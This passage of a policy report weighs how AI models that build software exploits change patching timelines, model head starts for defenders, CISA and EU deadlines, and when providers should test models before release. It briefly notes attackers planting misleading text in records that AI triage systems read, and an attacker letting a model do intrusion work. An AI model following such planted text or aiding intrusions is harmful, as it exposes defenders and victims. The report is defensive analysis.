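| A long espionage or theft campaign | Over weeks or months | End it early |
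| Sale or publication of an exploit | At any time once the exploit exists | Nothing afterwards |
| Malware that spreads by itself | Within hours of its release | Nothing afterwards |

Data theft is the hardest to classify. Monitoring can reduce the number of organizations that lose data, sometimes by a lot, but it can't help those that already have. A company can replace stolen passwords within a day, but nobody can recall stolen medical records or the names of a political party's donors. How much harm a late response can repair therefore depends on what was stolen, and it can differ greatly between campaigns of the same length.

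Self-spreading malware is the clearest case for acting before release. A provider might see an attacker build it and have a few hours to respond. Once released, it spreads without a model, an account or its author, as WannaCry did, so closing the attacker's account would not stop it.

If an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, the model's developer can do nothing about any of the harms in the table, including the slow ones. The victims and their security companies have plenty of time to notice a month-long campaign, but the developer never learns of it.

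## Choosing measures when monitoring would be too late

When monitoring can't act in time, other measures have to delay attackers, speed up patching or limit what an unpatched flaw lets attackers do. Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 such measures. They rated it strong for one (memory-safe programming languages), moderate for six and weak for eight. A weak grade often means only that nobody has measured the effect, so some of the eight may work well. Lbath and colleagues found no study that tested any of the 15 against attackers who use AI.

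### Testing a model and giving it to defenders first

By testing a model before release, a provider can learn what it can do with a patch while no outsider can misuse the model. The test needn't take long. In the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview built its eight Firefox exploits in roughly 12 hours. The testers should switch off the safeguards, allow many attempts and record near misses, because a model that builds most of an exploit may need only better tools to finish one. AI companies have set levels of cyber ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards before release, but Lbath and colleagues note that the companies mostly do the testing themselves.

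If the model turns out to be dangerous, the company can give it first to people who will use it to fix software. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, limiting access to selected partners under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Epoch AI, the programme has found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Pesoli and colleagues report that Mozilla credited the model with finding 271 bugs for Firefox 150 alone, including 180 rated high severity.

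The partners' head start lasted about four months, until the release of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model with a similar ability to build exploits. Other estimates of the lag of open-weight models run up to about eight months. The table applies the exposure formula to both periods, for owners who take 43 days to patch half of their systems (*h* = 43), and assumes that defenders find the flaw on the first day. A maker that works as fast as Chrome does on reports from AI systems then needs about 21 days to fix the flaw, while one that is typical of the Zero Day Initiative's programme needs about 110 days.

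| Head start | Unpatched at the end if a fix exists on day 0 | If the fix takes 21 days | If the fix takes 110 days | If nobody fixes the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 14% | 20% | 82% | 100% |
| 8 months | 2% | 3% | 12% | 100% |

A four-month head start is therefore plenty for a flaw in Chrome but hardly helps with a flaw whose maker takes the usual time to fix it. The formula also overstates the benefit of the longer head start, because some owners leave their machines unpatched for a long time. In Qualys's data, interpolation gives roughly 18% of machines still unpatched after four months and 11% after eight.

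The strongest objection is that most of the flaws have no fix. Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws by early November, and 629 of them had fixes. Even if all those fixes had been available on day 0, the average unpatched share across the 5,087 flaws would be 89% after four months and 88% after eight. Doubling the head start would therefore achieve almost nothing unless maintainers fixed more flaws. An unfixed flaw is safer than a published one while outsiders can't find it, but that protection weakens once attackers have a model as good as the one that found the flaw.

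A head start also helps only once. It lets defenders fix some old flaws and, while it lasts, keeps attackers from using the model on new patches. After it ends, whenever a new patch is released, no system has installed it yet and attackers can build an exploit within hours. Mozilla had early access and fixed hundreds of bugs, but GLM 5.3 still built attacks on six later versions of Firefox.

Some critics think restricting the strongest models is pointless because most attackers don't need them. An article on the security-policy site Lawfare describes an attacker with little apparent skill who gave Claude vague instructions and let it do much of the technical work. The models involved were Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and the article argues that the same attacker could now use Qwen 3.6 on a private computer. This is a good reason not to expect restrictions to stop ordinary break-ins, but the argument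 is weaker for difficult targets such as the Windows kernel, where only Mythos Preview gained full control in the June tests.

AI companies can also restrict a model by checking users' identities, as they already do for their cyber features. But Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of whether these checks reduce misuse.

Restricted release is still worthwhile for a model that is clearly more capable than anything attackers can download. Its value depends mostly on how the partners use the extra time, so a company should choose partners who can fix and distribute widely used software, and help them do so.

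### Getting patches installed sooner

Automatic updates shorten the owner's delay, but they don't by themselves make patching immediate. Lbath and colleagues cite studies in which updates that installed silently reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for updates that users had to install. With these values as *h*, 44% of the automatically updated machines would still be unpatched on day 32, compared with 58% of the others. On day 5, the gap would be smaller, at 88% compared with 92%. The studies date from 2009 and 2015, and current systems can do much better.

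Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service reaches most devices within a week, but many patches don't take effect until the device restarts, and the service forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight of its Windows exploits before any device on this schedule had received the patch. For some flaws, Microsoft can avoid these delays with emergency releases or with hotpatches, which work without a restart.

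Whether a company should delay a patch to test it depends on the flaw. Suppose 3% of updates break something, as in the study of third-party code described earlier. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and roughly 39% of those within a month, so an average flaw has about a 0.5% chance of being attacked in its first month. Even if every attack on the flaw reached the company, installing the patch immediately would be worthwhile only if an attack cost almost six times as much as a broken update.

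The result changes when one update fixes many flaws. If a monthly Windows update fixes 200 average flaws, there is about a 66% chance that attackers will use at least one of them within a month. The result changes even more for a flaw already under attack. A company with a 10% chance of being a victim should then install the update quickly if an attack would cost more than about a third as much as a broken update. Always testing patches for two weeks and always installing them on the first day are therefore both poor rules.

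Software makers can shorten the wait for a fix by releasing updates more often. Xiao and colleagues report that Mozilla recently moved its smaller Firefox updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. If fixes become ready at random times, this cuts the average wait for the next release from about 15 days to between three and four. But GLM 5.3 needed at most two days to attack each of six Firefox versions, and those versions all came out within about 40 days, so Mozilla was already releasing updates about weekly. Weekly releases greatly reduce the number of days on which an attacker can use such an exploit, but they can't prevent the attack.

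### Official deadlines

In June 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets new patching deadlines for US civilian federal agencies. One reason CISA (2026) gives is that AI may further shorten the time between a patch and an attack. Agencies must start meeting the deadlines by 7 December 2026, and CISA will consider every year whether to shorten them, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

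The deadline depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. These are the deadlines for flaws under attack on internet-facing systems:

| What the attacker gains | Attack can be automated | Attack cannot be automated |
|---|---|---|
| Partial control | 3 days | 2 weeks |
| Full control | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in | 3 days, plus a check for a break-in |

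Other flaws have longer deadlines of up to 60 days, and the least urgent can wait until the system's next major upgrade, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. This should keep the work manageable. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* reports that at one agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for an upgrade.

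In the PaperCut campaign, the patches came out on 27 August and the attacker reached the first victim on 31 August. An organization that patched within three days would have been safe from that attacker, though not from others who were already using the flaws. An organization that took 43 days to patch would have been vulnerable throughout the campaign.

But under the guidance that accompanies the directive, the deadline runs from when CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue, which can be days after the patch, so a short deadline protects people only if CISA learns of attacks quickly. When the PHP2Shell flaws entered the catalogue in October, agencies had until Thursday 29 October to patch them, according to Federal News Network's *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026). That was eight days after PHP's patches and at least five days after most of the firewall break-ins.

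The directive partly allows for this by requiring a check for earlier break-ins when attackers could have gained full control, since a patch doesn't remove someone who is already inside. The guidance tells agencies to first save evidence from the computer's memory, which is erased when the machine is switched off, and then install critical patches within 24 hours of the listing.

*US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that if an agency can't fix a flaw in three days, it can disable the software or take it off the internet. Cybersecurity Dive points out that software makers sometimes need more than three days to write a patch, so an agency might have to work without a critical system until one arrives. Many agencies also have small security teams and incomplete lists of their equipment.

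Nobody knows yet how many agencies will comply. SecurityWeek reports that agencies faced no penalty for missing a deadline under the previous directive. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's programme for approving cloud services, is making matching rules mandatory by the same December date, so the deadlines will also affect some private companies. CISA can only encourage other organisations to follow them.

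The organizations that most need to patch faster may be the least likely to take this advice. Murphy and Stone cite survey results in which only 40% of British businesses used two-factor authentication and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. They also find that such companies tend to raise their security spending sharply only after a successful attack. Automatic updates would help these companies much more than another patching deadline.

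### Protecting systems that have no patch

A filter at the edge of a network can block an attack before it reaches the vulnerable program. A company such as Cloudflare can add a rule for all its customers at once, and none of them has to restart anything. One such filter stopped the PaperCut attacker at one victim.

Filters reduce exposure without changing the time to patch. Suppose half of all vulnerable systems are behind a filter that protects 80% of them. Five days after a patch is released, slow patchers still have 92% of their systems unpatched, but attackers can reach only 55%. Patching alone would take about 37 days to reduce the share that far. The 50% and 80% figures are invented, and nobody has published real ones. An attacker may also find a form of the attack that the rule misses, or come through a part of the network that the filter doesn't cover. The PaperCut case shows that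 a filter can work, but one victim is little evidence of how often it will.

Owners can isolate equipment that they can't patch, such as an old hospital scanner, by putting it on a separate network that only a few computers can reach. Official guidance recommends this, but Lbath and colleagues found no measurement of its effect. Isolation is still sensible, because an attacker who can't reach a machine can't exploit it directly. Keeping the machine isolated is difficult when staff need to move data to and from it.

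The evidence for isolating parts of a program from one another is better. Chrome's Site Isolation runs different websites in separate processes, which makes it harder for a malicious site to read another site's data. It covers 94 flaws reported between 2014 and 2018, and new reports of such flaws fell from nine to two in six months. The numbers are small, but they come from a widely used browser. This kind of isolation often forces an attacker to find a second flaw, as GLM 5.3 had to do in Firefox.

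AI could also help owners monitor their own networks, which would work even against attackers who run an open-weight model privately. Results so far are mixed. One vendor reports that 80% of its AI system's alarms were correct over 120 days, but in another study AI triage missed at least 40% of the attack alerts in one scenario. Attackers can also put misleading text into the records the AI reads. Having such a system therefore doesn't justify delaying a patch.

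### Writing software with fewer flaws

Many serious flaws let an attacker read or change parts of a computer's memory that a program should protect. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes. On Android, memory flaws fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025, as Google moved new code to safer languages. A drop this large over six years is hard to explain by a rise in other flaws, which would also lower the share. Lbath and colleagues rate this evidence as strong.

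Memory-safe languages reduce the number of flaws to exploit or patch, but don't change how long either takes. Their main weakness is that they help slowly, because most old code remains in the old languages. AI has so far translated programs of at most a few thousand lines from C to safe Rust, far less than an operating system contains. Memory safety also can't prevent other mistakes, such as forgetting to check a user's permission.

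Makers can reduce risk sooner by removing code that people don't need, because owners then never have to patch it. In one study, researchers removed 50% to 85% of the code that attackers could reach in the Linux kernel by tailoring the kernel to its actual use. More recently, a company used an AI model on OpenSSH, a program for remote access, to remove a fifth of the code that strangers can reach before logging in.

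Scanning one's own code with AI also looks promising. Three companies that did so have shipped many times more fixes than before. The number of fixes doesn't show how many flaws remain, but scanning one's own code avoids one of the worst delays, because the people who find a flaw can also fix it. Owners who patch slowly may suffer at first, since each fix gives attackers another patch to study. Companies with early access to a strong model should therefore begin with the software most exposed to attack, as Lbath and colleagues recommend.

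### Fixes written by AI

AI can shorten the maker's delay by writing the patch as well as finding the flaw. Maintainers accepted 69% of the patches from one programme that used AI with human review, and all the Linux kernel fixes that one AI agent adapted for older versions, according to Lbath and colleagues. But people chose and checked these patches before sending them, and in one benchmark, a model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities.

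Checking patches is the harder part to automate. In another benchmark, an AI judge agreed with careful human readers on 85% of fixes, so a project that relied on it might accept quite a few bad fixes or reject good ones. Pesoli and colleagues expect maintainers' review and release work to become the main bottleneck as AI makes reports easier to produce.

A rough calculation suggests that money needn't be the obstacle. Maintainers haven't fixed 4,458 of the vulnerabilities in Anthropic's reports. If reviewing and merging a ready-made patch took ten hours on average and an hour cost $100, clearing them all would cost about $4.5 million. Even several times that would be a small sum for a large AI company. Finding reviewers who know the code well enough is harder. Lbath and colleagues advise funders to pay for reviews and patches before paying for more findings, which seems right given these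 numbers.

### Shorter secrecy and hidden fixes

The usual 90-day secrecy period is based on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw soon, but that assumption is getting weaker. VulnCheck found that maintainers seem to have patched several flaws on Anthropic's list before Anthropic reported them. The maintainers may have found these flaws themselves, or another researcher may have found them first, as the security company AISLE did with a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL.

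A shorter disclosure period reduces the chance that someone else finds the same flaw before the details are published. At the 2017 estimate of 5.7% a year, that chance is about 1.4% in 90 days, which is small enough to ignore for most flaws. If AI raised the yearly chance tenfold, to 57%, the chance would be about 19% in 90 days and 7% in 30. But publishing the details after 30 days would expose every user of a product whose maker still had no patch. Chrome's developers could meet a 30-day limit for most AI-found flaws. Most makers in the Zero Day Initiative's programme currently couldn't, although a shorter deadline might make them work faster.

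It would be better to set the period by how easily others could find the flaw and how fast the maker can fix it, with an early release if attacks begin. The finder can help by including a tested patch with the report.

Open-source projects could also keep a fix private until the finished release is available. This would have closed the 19-day median gap that Xiao and colleagues found for Firefox, and GLM 5.3 would not have had the fixes it used. But fewer people can review and test a private fix, and many volunteer projects have no private system for doing so. Hiding the code also doesn't protect users after the release, because Mythos Preview could work out Windows flaws from the finished programs. Projects with frequent releases and paid security staff would benefit most.

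### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of software and connected devices to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates. Its reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027. When a maker has reliable evidence that somebody is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must report this to the authorities on a schedule of 24 hours, 72 hours and 14 days. The reports go through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

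Mayoral-Vilches argues that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act was designed for slower attackers. The European Commission proposed it on 15 September 2022, about ten weeks before ChatGPT was released, and the final text never treats AI as a tool attackers might use. The law relies on attacks being rare enough to notice and on manufacturers being able to fix flaws before attackers use them. It also requires a product to pass a security assessment only when it goes on sale and after any substantial change, though an AI model could find a serious flaw a week after the assessment.

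The PaperCut campaign took place shortly before the duty began, but it shows how the deadlines would work. If PaperCut had learned of the attacks from the first break-in on 31 August, its 24-hour report would have been due when the attacker had taken over between 78 and 223 servers, and its 72-hour report after the last break-in that GreyNoise lists. However, other attackers were already using the flaws on 27 August. If PaperCut had known about them that day, the first report would have been due three days before this attacker started. The schedule is therefore fast enough to help against later waves of attacks, provided the maker notices the early ones and the authorities pass on the warning.

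The broader criticism seems partly right. A certificate from the day of sale is poor evidence of security a year later, and AI makes that evidence weaker. But Mayoral-Vilches relies on the Zero Day Clock for the claim that makers can no longer fix flaws in time, and much of the fall in the Clock's figures comes from how it counts. Mayoral-Vilches also proposes continuous checking by AI security agents as the remedy, and works for Alias Robotics, which develops such agents. The law still requires makers to supply updates after the sale, which many makers of cheap devices might not do otherwise.

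### A decision procedure

An assessor can use these questions to decide whether a provider may rely on monitoring or should test a model before release. If nobody can answer a question, the assessor should assume the worse answer, since withdrawing a hosted model doesn't take back the exploits people have already built with it.

1. Could the model help attackers do something that they can't already do with a model they can download? If published results on similar tasks show clearly that it couldn't, a full test would add little, and the provider can rely on monitoring. Otherwise, continue.
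2. Will people be able to download the model? If so, test it before release, because the developer won't see how they use it and can't recall it.
3. How soon would half of the damage occur after the first misuse? Use the fastest plausible attack. In the PaperCut campaign it took about 32 hours, but malware that spreads by itself could be faster.
4. How long does the provider take to detect such misuse and stop the damage? Use its slow cases as well as its typical ones. If this takes longer than the answer to question 3, test before release.
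5. Would closing the account stop the damage? If the attacker could continue with a finished exploit or another company's model, test before release.
6. Could someone repair the damage afterwards? If the likely harm includes stolen medical records or other losses that nobody can undo, test before release, even if monitoring would protect most of the victims.
7. If the test shows that the model can build exploits, would a head start lead to installed patches? Estimate how many flaws the makers would fix in that time and how many owners would install the fixes. If the answer is most of them, give the model to defenders first. If it is few, a head start alone isn't enough, and the provider should keep the dangerous abilities behind filters that block requests, or withhold the model's weights, until other protections are in place.
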